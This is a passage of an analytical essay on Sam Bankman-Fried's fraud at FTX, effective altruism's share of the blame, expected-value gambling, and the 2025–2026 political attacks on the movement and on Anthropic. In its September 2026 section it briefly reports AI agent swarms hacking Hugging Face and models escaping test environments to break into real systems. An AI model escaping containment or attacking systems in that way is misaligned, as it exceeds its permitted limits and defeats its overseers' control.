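Wang, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues, pleaded guilty and testified against him. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). He also found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand.

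Bankman-Fried's main defence is that FTX always owned more than it owed and merely ran short of cash. Some of his investments did very well after the bankruptcy. Molly White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that FTX's stake in Anthropic helped substantially to repay customers. Most customers have been able to claim back more than their accounts were worth in dollars on the day of the bankruptcy. But a customer who had held one bitcoin was owed about $17,000, and two years later a bitcoin cost around $100,000.

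The federal appeals court in Manhattan rejected this defence in June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that Bankman-Fried defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". Whether the investments paid off made no legal difference. The same reasoning applies to the ethics of the case, because secretly gambling with someone's savings wrongs them even if the gamble succeeds.

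In September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and the forfeiture, which he calls a "crushing fine" (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). White thought the Court unlikely to take the case. Bankman-Fried has also applied for a presidential pardon, but it is a kind that takes effect only after a sentence is complete, so it wouldn't free him. Asked about the application, the White House pointed to a January interview in which Donald Trump had said he wouldn't pardon Bankman-Fried (CNN, 2026).

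### What the movement's leaders had heard

Alameda nearly fell apart in its first months. In early 2018 its other managers confronted Bankman-Fried over what they saw as reckless trading, poor record-keeping and dishonesty, and tried to make him leave. He refused, and in April Mac Aulay and about half the staff left.

Time magazine reported in March 2023 that several people from this group had taken their concerns to leaders of effective altruism, including MacAskill, in 2018 and 2019. They said Bankman-Fried lied, ignored ordinary business controls and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. One former employee told Time that MacAskill had treated the matter as one person's word against another's, although nearly every experienced effective altruist at the firm had left over the same concerns.

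None of these people claimed to have foreseen a fraud on this scale, and FTX didn't exist when they left Alameda. They had been alarmed partly because the firm couldn't find about $4 million of a cryptocurrency, which turned up later, according to Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*. An outsider could easily have taken the dispute for a bitter quarrel between business partners, particularly once Bankman-Fried became enormously successful.

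Leaders of effective altruism knew of serious allegations about Bankman-Fried's honesty and had no way to check his accounts. That was reason enough not to recommend him to others, even without proof of a crime. In March 2022 MacAskill texted Elon Musk to suggest that Bankman-Fried might help with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied that he very much did.

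Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, was the charity most exposed to FTX. Two trustees of its British arm had roles in Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. One was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and the other, MacAskill, was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry in December 2022 and published the results in May 2024 in *Charity Inquiry* (2024).

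Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) reports that the commission had been concerned about perceived conflicts of interest but found no evidence of improper conduct by the trustees. The commission's head of investigations said the trustees had moved quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve any conflicts between the charity and FTX. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the finding of no wrongdoing and the commission's remark that the charity had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity", although that remark suggests there had been problems to correct.

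News reports differ on how much money was involved. Civil Society reports just over £3 million, while Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reports $26.8 million. The larger figure probably includes donations to Effective Ventures' American arm, which the British regulator doesn't oversee.

Effective Ventures also hired a law firm, Mintz, to investigate. Mintz interviewed dozens of witnesses. Effective Ventures announced that the firm had found no evidence that anyone at the organization had known about the fraud, but it did not publish the report.

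These findings clear the leaders of complicity, but not of poor judgment. The regulator was checking whether a charity's money was safe and whether its trustees had done their legal duty, so it had no reason to rule on whether MacAskill should have believed Alameda's former employees in 2018. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, the organisation's account of its reforms, also covers only what Effective Ventures did, apart from an appendix on prominent members' thoughts about FTX. Nobody has published an independent account of who in the movement knew what about Bankman-Fried's character, and what they did about it.

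Within days of the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that it should make people doubt their ability to predict threats to all of humanity. Hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund had seen the risk to the fund's own existence, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. The comparison is a little unfair, since professional investors with access to FTX's executives missed the fraud too. Cowen's point is a better argument for humility than for ignoring existential risk.

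### A bet on the world

The best-known evidence that Bankman-Fried's ethics were dangerous also came from Cowen, who interviewed him in March 2022. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said yes, provided the second Earth really added value, as it would in a separate universe.

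Call the present value of the world 1. The expected value of one round is:

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02

Each round therefore raises expected value by 2%, and ten rounds raise it by about 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). But the world survives only if all ten rounds are wins, which has a probability of 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. That outcome leaves 1,024 Earths and supplies all of the expected value.

| Rounds | Expected value | Chance that anything survives | Value if it survives |
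|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 26% | 4 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |

A person who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop playing this game, because playing one more round always has an expected value 2% higher than stopping. But someone who never stops is certain to lose everything. Cowen made this point, and Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with an enormously valuable existence.

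Professional gamblers don't bet like this. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, they would stake the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For a double-or-nothing bet, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. At these odds it is 2% (0.51 − 0.49), but Bankman-Fried had agreed to stake 100%.

Bankman-Fried had considered the Kelly criterion and decided it was too cautious for him. In December 2020 he discussed on Twitter a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. Under the Kelly criterion, someone with $100,000 should stake about $10,000, but he said he would stake more like $50,000 because he meant to give his money away. A second million does much less for a rich person than the first, but so many people need help that a second million given to charity may do nearly as much good as the first.

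Effective altruists had encouraged this thinking. 80,000 Hours argued that altruists should generally take more risks than people who want money for themselves, because many others are giving to the same causes and some of them will succeed. In April 2022 its podcast interviewed Bankman-Fried about his "high-risk approach to crypto and doing good".

The argument is right for someone who supplies a tiny share of a cause's money. It works badly for a donor as big as Bankman-Fried, because the best grants usually get funded first. If the good his money does rises with the square root of the amount, doubling his fortune would do only 1.41 times as much good, so he should stake it all on doubling it only if his chance of winning is above 71% (1/1.41). The argument also doesn't justify risking other people's deposits.

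These reasons for refusing a bet don't apply to Cowen's game, because the prize is a whole new world of people, which isn't subject to the diminishing returns of money. The problem of fanaticism remains, but someone who finds that problem difficult can still refuse to play. Longtermists have more reason than most people to refuse, because they want everyone else to stop taking risks like a 49% chance of ending the world. Yet their movement, which was devoted to preventing extinction, had made a celebrity of Bankman-Fried, who said he would play.

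### Did he believe it?

The evidence linking the game to the crime comes mainly from Ellison, who testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian. He thought that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in utilitarianism, she said, because the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would create the most utility. He had also told her that he would toss a coin that would destroy the world if he lost, as long as the world would be more than twice as good if he won. Kaplan repeated the remark about the coin at sentencing to explain Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk.

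Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to portray Bankman-Fried as having strange and dangerous beliefs. But her testimony matches what he had told Cowen before anyone suspected him of wrongdoing. It is fairly good evidence that he held these views, and weaker evidence that he stole because of them.

Bankman-Fried's comments after the collapse leave it unclear whether he believed in effective altruism. In messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, he agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been for the sake of his reputation, and mocked a "dumb game" in which people say the right things so that everyone will like them. He later said that he had meant corporate displays of virtue and not his giving. If the messages did refer to his giving, he used effective altruism as a disguise, and its doctrines can hardly have driven him to crime. But he was convicted of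 fraud, so neither statement is strong evidence of what he believed.

Bankman-Fried's spending doesn't settle whether altruism motivated him. Alameda and FTX put customers' deposits into start-ups, charity and politics, as an altruist with a grand plan might, but also into luxury property in the Bahamas. The appeals court wrote that Bankman-Fried used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank". He could have wanted to save the world and also enjoyed being rich and famous.

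### The warnings that effective altruists had published

Defenders point out that the movement's best-known writers had warned against causing harm for a good end. Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that people who think something immensely important is at stake will be tempted to do whatever it takes, that they must never give in, and that one person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause. In a 2017 article for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd advised against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even when the salary could do a lot of good. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, MacAskill wrote that naive calculations that favour causing harm for a good end are almost never correct in practice.

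Holden Karnofsky warned of the perils of maximisation in a September 2022 essay on the EA Forum. He argued that people who try to maximise one thing will give up everything else for it, so they had better be right about what that thing is. Effective altruists aren't sure what they should maximise. He thought the movement had mostly avoided disaster because its members were moderate, decent people who didn't take its core idea to its conclusion.

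These passages refute the claim that effective altruists taught people to commit fraud. Critics can fairly say that Karnofsky's essay supports a different complaint, which is that if a doctrine is safe only because most of its followers don't fully act on it, someone eventually will. The movement also sought unusually ambitious people who took arguments seriously, and one would expect such people to ignore advice to be moderate.

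Utilitarians reply that Bankman-Fried calculated badly. Fraud on that scale usually comes to light and then ruins the victims, the cause and anyone who trusted the fraudster, so a competent utilitarian would have kept to the rule against stealing. This is surely true of FTX, but it makes the wrongness of theft depend on a forecast by the person who wants the money and thinks he is cleverer than everyone else. People therefore have reason to treat the rule as binding even when their own calculations favour breaking it, which is roughly what Ord and MacAskill had recommended.

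Effective altruists, even strong longtermists, can accept absolute prohibitions, and those who do can condemn the fraud without calculating its consequences. But Bankman-Fried didn't accept such prohibitions, and nobody in the movement made his good standing depend on it. He remained the movement's most celebrated donor for eight months after saying in public that he would gamble with the existence of the world.

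### Greed, debts and missing accounts

People commit fraud without being influenced by effective altruism, as Bernard Madoff and the executives of Enron did. So did Alex Mashinsky, who ran the cryptocurrency lender Celsius and was sentenced to 12 years in prison for fraud. While FTX was operating, cryptocurrency firms handled huge sums with little supervision, and many of them failed in 2022.

What happened at FTX also looks like a familiar kind of fraud, one that people with no interest in ethics commit when they want to hide a loss and hope to make the money back before anyone notices. In the middle of 2022, after cryptocurrency prices crashed, lenders asked Alameda, which was in serious trouble, for their money back. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money, and that she drew up several misleading balance sheets, from which he chose one to show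 a lender.

Nobody at FTX was in a position to stop Bankman-Fried. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy and had earlier overseen what was left of Enron, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. FTX had no proper accounting department, couldn't produce a full list of its employees, and let managers approve payments with emojis in a chat. Independent directors and an ordinary audit might have exposed the missing deposits, regardless of what Bankman-Fried believed about expected value.

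MacAskill came to favour this kind of explanation. In interviews in 2024 he drew on *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar criminals by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes found that they seldom weigh costs and benefits before breaking the law. They mostly act on intuition and barely think about the victims. On this account, Bankman-Fried's theft did not result from a calculation, and better calculations wouldn't have prevented it. MacAskill has an obvious interest in this conclusion, although Soltes reached his findings years before FTX existed.

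Greed and weak controls are enough to explain how a fraud like this could happen, but effective altruism may still have contributed in several largely unrelated ways.

Effective altruism very probably influenced Bankman-Fried's choice of career. Without MacAskill's suggestion, he might have become a physicist or worked for an animal charity. The movement is therefore part of the history of FTX, but influencing his choice of career does not make it to blame for the fraud he later committed.

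Effective altruists bear more responsibility for the trust they gave Bankman-Fried. They supplied early capital and employees and spoke well of him to outsiders. Ellison, Wang and Singh shared his ideals, worked in his office and lived with him for part of the time. People who believe that their boss is earning billions for the world's poorest, or for the survival of humanity, may find it harder to report him. This is only a plausible guess, but it would help explain why three people with no criminal past went along with him for so long.

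There is least evidence for the accusation that expected-value reasoning led him to steal. Ellison's testimony supports it and so does the interview with Cowen, but no known document shows Bankman-Fried weighing the good that customers' money could do against the chance of getting caught. It seems likely that his philosophy made him more comfortable with enormous risks and gave him an excuse for ignoring rules that got in his way. He held much of that philosophy before he met MacAskill, though, and thousands of people who share it have never defrauded anyone. (Very few of them have had the chance to steal $8 billion.)

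### What members said in December 2022

Within days of the collapse, effective altruists began to argue about what to change. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, added questions about FTX to its annual survey of effective altruists. It designed them with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the organisations the questions covered. In all, 1,312 people answered them, including 300 who had already finished the main survey and used a separate link.

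Only 25% of respondents agreed that the crisis had given them concerns about the principles or philosophy of effective altruism, while 66% disagreed. The crisis gave more of them concerns about the movement's central organisations, such as Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours (58%), the leaders of those organisations (48%), and the community and its norms (55%). 31% had substantially lost trust in the community's leaders or public figures.

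On a ten-point scale, respondents' average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. Rethink Priorities called this drop significant but small. Some members considered it large, because people rarely use the bottom half of such a scale. Relying on memory may have exaggerated the change, but satisfaction also fell at every level of involvement among people who took the main survey later in the year.

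Members were divided on whether the community should look very different after the collapse, with 39% in favor and 42% against. More members thought it had responded well so far (47%) than thought it had not (21%).

Longtermists worried less than people who prioritised global poverty and mental health, although the Future Fund had mainly supported longtermist work. They also trusted the central organisations more. This may reflect loyalty, or it may mean that people focused on global poverty already doubted the movement's direction. Men were less concerned than other respondents about the principles and norms.

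The survey closed on 1 January 2023, about seven weeks after the bankruptcy, and mostly reached people who were at least moderately involved in effective altruism. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that those who felt most let down might have already left or might not have wanted to answer. Angry people may also have been more willing than others to take part, so the results could be biased in either direction. But the 66% figure covers only people who still considered themselves effective altruists, and it would probably have been lower if the survey had included everyone who did in October 2022.

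The survey also came three months before Time's report about the early warnings. Two scandals broke in between, one over sexual misconduct by a prominent member and the other over an old racist email by Nick Bostrom. One reader of the results expected a survey in March to look significantly worse.

### What members did afterwards

The general public had barely heard of effective altruism, and some of the movement's leaders concluded from early surveys that FTX hadn't changed attitudes very much. By the first anniversary of the bankruptcy, other members were disputing this with data on people's behaviour, which reflects those who cancel a subscription or stop donating, while a survey can miss them.

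The Centre for Effective Altruism's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse, then lost an average of 153 a month from December 2022 to September 2023. New pledges to Giving What We Can were about 70% below the previous year's rate. The number of monthly donors to EA Funds, which pools donations from individuals, had grown every year since 2017, but in September 2023 it was about 20% lower than a year earlier.

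| Measure | Before the collapse | After it, to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | Up 289 a month | Down 153 a month |
| EA Funds donors in December, compared with November | 36% more, on average over five years | 6% more, in 2022 |
| People logged in to the EA Forum each month | Up 143% in a year (October 2022) | No change in a year (August 2023) |

These numbers, especially the donor figures, suggest that FTX's collapse noticeably changed the movement. Many people decide what to give in December, but in 2022 the usual December rise almost disappeared, within weeks of the bankruptcy.

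80,000 Hours had fewer website visitors, new newsletter subscribers and applications for career advice in the first half of 2023, but over a longer period its numbers held up much better than most. A member of its staff interpreted the drop as a return to historically normal growth after an exceptional year. That explanation fits the EA Forum, which had been growing unsustainably fast, but not the newsletter, which had grown steadily for years before it started to shrink.

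It is also unclear how much of the decline was due to disgust. MacAskill's book had brought the movement a burst of publicity in August 2022, so some fall was likely anyway. The loss of the Future Fund's money had removed some of the budget for finding new members, and Giving What We Can hadn't run its usual January pledge drive. Cryptocurrency and technology share prices had dropped sharply in 2022, which made some donors poorer. But public interest in AI risk soared after ChatGPT was released that same November, and one would have expected a movement so closely associated with the subject to grow.

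The public totals for newsletter subscriptions combine cancellations with new subscriptions, and it would help to have them separately. An unusual rise in cancellations would probably mean that subscribers had become disillusioned, whereas a fall in new subscriptions could just be due to less advertising.

A person who kept the same job and gave to the same malaria charity but stopped using the effective altruism name would also barely show up in these figures. In the December survey, 38% said that the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism.

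## Attacks by technology investors and the US government

Effective altruism lost members and money because of FTX's collapse, but its most powerful opponents disliked it for other reasons. They came from the technology industry and wanted companies to build AI faster. Some later took jobs in the US government.

### Accelerationists and the OpenAI board

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with few restraints. Their online movement is called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a joke at effective altruism's expense. In December 2023, Forbes identified one of its founders, who posted as "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

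Marc Andreessen supplied arguments that officials later used. His June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they sincerely thought alcohol harmful and bootleggers supported because they would profit. In this comparison, the Baptists are people who fear AI and the bootleggers are chief executives who hope regulation will protect them from new competitors. He also predicted that rules on AI output would keep expanding, as he thought speech rules on social media had.

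That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names for what he saw as a decades-long campaign against technology. He evidently disliked AI ethics as much as AI safety. Few longtermists would object to his hopes for a population of 50 billion or more and the settlement of other planets, but he disagreed with them about restraining technology. Molly White criticized both sides in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, attributing their movements to "techno-utopianism, inflated egos, and greed".

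On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

Two of the four directors who voted against Altman had clear ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable ties. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI had also come with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, which he gave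 up in 2021.

The directors have since spoken mostly about Altman's honesty. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Toner said the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that the board had acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired reached a similar conclusion in 2024 and blamed a breakdown in trust, though OpenAI published only a summary.

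Effective altruism may still have had some influence. Directors who expect AI to be dangerous have more reason than most to insist that a chief executive tell them the truth, and less reason to worry about the share price. But under OpenAI's charter, the company's primary duty was to humanity, so a director could put that duty before the investors without being an effective altruist.

The board explained itself badly. It also approached Dario Amodei about taking over OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic, but he declined. Many people in Silicon Valley had a lot of money in OpenAI, and to them it looked as if one faction was trying to capture or destroy the company.

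### Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture

When Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, people from the same investment circles joined his administration. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, became the White House's "AI and crypto czar". Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, became a senior adviser on AI.

Sacks's best-known attack on Anthropic responded to an essay by company co-founder Jack Clark. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. On 14 October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said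 was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

This was Andreessen's bootlegger argument, applied to one company. Some of the facts support it. Anthropic had opposed a federal plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and it was the only major AI company to back California's new transparency law, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). But most of that law's requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they burden Anthropic and its largest rivals and mostly spare the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect. Sacks could reply that such thresholds tend to fall over time, but that would be an objection to a possible future law rather than the current one.

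Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published a long rebuttal in which he took care to agree with JD Vance that AI should do more to help people and less to harm them. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic, and Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology companies that might prefer lighter rules.

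Krishnan claimed that the "EA" (effective altruism) and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left, resented its loss of influence, and was trying to "sneak in" laws for the whole country through California. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks turned from Anthropic to a wider network, claiming that effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose propaganda made Americans distrust AI. ("Doomer" is a hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction.) Eva Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and the media. Weiss-Blatt also wrote the Techdirt article that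 quoted William MacAskill's 2012 comment on existential risk.

Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of groups that she said promoted strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to four donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. She calculated that they had spent over $1 billion on existential risk from AI, and named Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source.

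The funding links are largely real, and Open Philanthropy had published most of its own. AlgorithmWatch puts Open Philanthropy's grants for research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, at $336 million. But these four donors are hardly a single faction. Buterin himself promotes a form of accelerationism he calls "d/acc", which favours technologies that help people defend themselves. Bankman-Fried's fund had closed three years before Sacks wrote.

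Sacks and Weiss-Blatt drew two further conclusions that the map can't support. One is that the groups act together. Weiss-Blatt called them a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one, and she is probably right that many would be much smaller without these donors. But her map includes university laboratories and blogs, and a grant record doesn't show that the donor told the recipient what to say. Matthew Adelstein thought the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that many of the people it funded to work on AI policy didn't particularly share its worries about catastrophe.

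Sacks also concluded that the money made Americans distrust AI. He cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI did more good than harm. The same survey found similar figures in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), where these donors have spent far less, so propaganda in Washington doesn't easily explain the low American figure. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers that the billionaires talk about.

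Much of the money didn't pay for publicity, either. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, posted on the movement's forum, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker attributed most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who had worked for years behind the scenes. He considered public argument a small part of the work. His account is a good answer to the charge of propaganda, but it won't reassure critics who suspect effective altruists of working out of public view.

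Other conservatives made larger claims in 2026. In May the New York Post called effective altruism "cult-like" and accused it of placing more than 80 journalists in leading newsrooms. Awesome Capital's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026) excerpts the article. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, figures quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. A total that large probably includes grants to fight malaria and improve farm animal welfare, since Coefficient Giving funds much besides AI safety.

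The Bull Moose Project also reported that almost all the candidates these donors supported were Democrats, which is plausible because few effective altruists lean right. Some voters had disliked the movement's political money before Sacks did. In 2022, a committee funded by Bankman-Fried spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former Oxford researcher who ran unsuccessfully for Congress in Oregon. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", according to MIT Technology Review.

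But the accelerationists have their own network. The New York Post's article on the Bull Moose figures quoted Nathan Leamer, who accused people pushing "AI doomerism" of having no regard for the consequences. Leamer runs Build American AI, an offshoot of a political committee that Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president helped fund.

### September 2026: the warnings

By the autumn of 2026, people who worried about AI could point to recent incidents. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real computer systems.

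On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

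Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. A company exaggerating the danger to sell its products probably wouldn't want its head of alignment to say that.

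Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, answered Coxon at a conference on 10 September. He described a "doom loop" in which fears about jobs, data centres and extinction had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He expected the free market and cooperation between companies and the government to deal with the harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

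Two days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Altman agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also wanted to slow down.

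### September 2026: the government's answer

Trump replied on Monday 14 September in a series of posts, writing that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that share prices slipped that morning because investors thought a slowdown would reduce demand for chips and data centres.

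The same day, Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during an on-stage interview at the *All-In* summit and assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Sacks and his co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and competition from open-source AI. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes Trump as adding his own grievances to this theory by listing AI risk as a hoax alongside the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

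Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This undermines Sacks's accusation of a year earlier, because Amodei can hardly be asking for strict rules to get rich if they would ruin Anthropic. Both accusations could be true only if they referred to different rules.

Early that week the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" from the account of its chief technology officer, Michael. He told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Michael had helped to lead the department's failed negotiations with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, so his office was already in a dispute with the company when the slogan was posted.

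Nolan and Forlini report that, in the same quarrel, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Gold (2026) writes in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that by 17 September the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

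### The memo about Dario Amodei

The following week a memo on effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote it. They don't name the adviser.

The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possibly machine minds over Americans. It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and calls their connections, including Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, "The Anthropic knot". It also mentions Bankman-Fried, and brings up abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds without tying any of these issues directly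 to Dario Amodei.

Anthropic had answered this kind of charge before the memo, when both Amodeis told interviewers that they didn't identify with the movement. Those denials could be true even though Dario Amodei was plainly close to the movement's leaders. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. But Toby Ord and MacAskill, not Amodei, founded the movement, and a person can leave a circle of friends or stop sharing its views.

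A second document appeared before Amodei had dinner with Trump on 27 September. It was not an internal White House paper, and in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, Curi (2026) couldn't establish who had written it. The document accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties", and treated the dispute with the Pentagon as proof that he didn't trust the president. It also imitated Trump's style, answering one of Amodei's predictions about jobs with "WRONG!"

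The administration invited Amodei to dinner in the same month that it attacked him, probably because his company was too important to shut out. The dinner took place two days after a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon. Asked beforehand about Amodei's wish to slow down, Trump said, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win'" (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*).

### Ideology, control, strangeness and disloyalty

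Michael's charge of ideology is partly true. Effective altruists paid to train many AI safety researchers, and their ideas influenced people who now run AI companies. But this doesn't affect whether the researchers are right, any more than transhumanism's ancestry does. The charge also doesn't fit several of the people who gave the warnings. Musk, Altman and Bernie Sanders, who wanted to pause AI development after reading Coxon's posts, have little in common and are not effective altruists.

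Critics also complain that safety advocates want to control what companies build and what their products say. Andreessen feared censorship, Krishnan feared laws made in California, and Hegseth objected to a supplier that set conditions for the armed forces. Hegseth's objection raises the serious question of why Anthropic's executives should decide what the military may do, when voters can remove a government that misuses AI but can't remove the executives. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had asked much the same question about scholars of existential risk.

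However, a company doesn't control a buyer by refusing to sell on the buyer's terms. Michael said in September that the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, which suggests Anthropic had little power to force the military into submission.

The charge of strangeness is most directly about values. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that colleagues had earlier advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. The memo's list of priorities is a caricature, but it has a real basis. Effective altruists count a foreigner's life as equal to a compatriot's, some work on the welfare of shrimp, and strong longtermists think that future people matter more in total than the living. *Misanthropic Altruism* also appeals to ordinary feeling, accusing the movement of treating a parent's preference for their own daughter as an evolutionary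 defect.

The charge of disloyalty is against Amodei himself and has nothing to do with effective altruism. He once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord", and the president is entitled to resent it. But most of the second brief could apply to any chief executive who had criticised Trump.

### The argument about China

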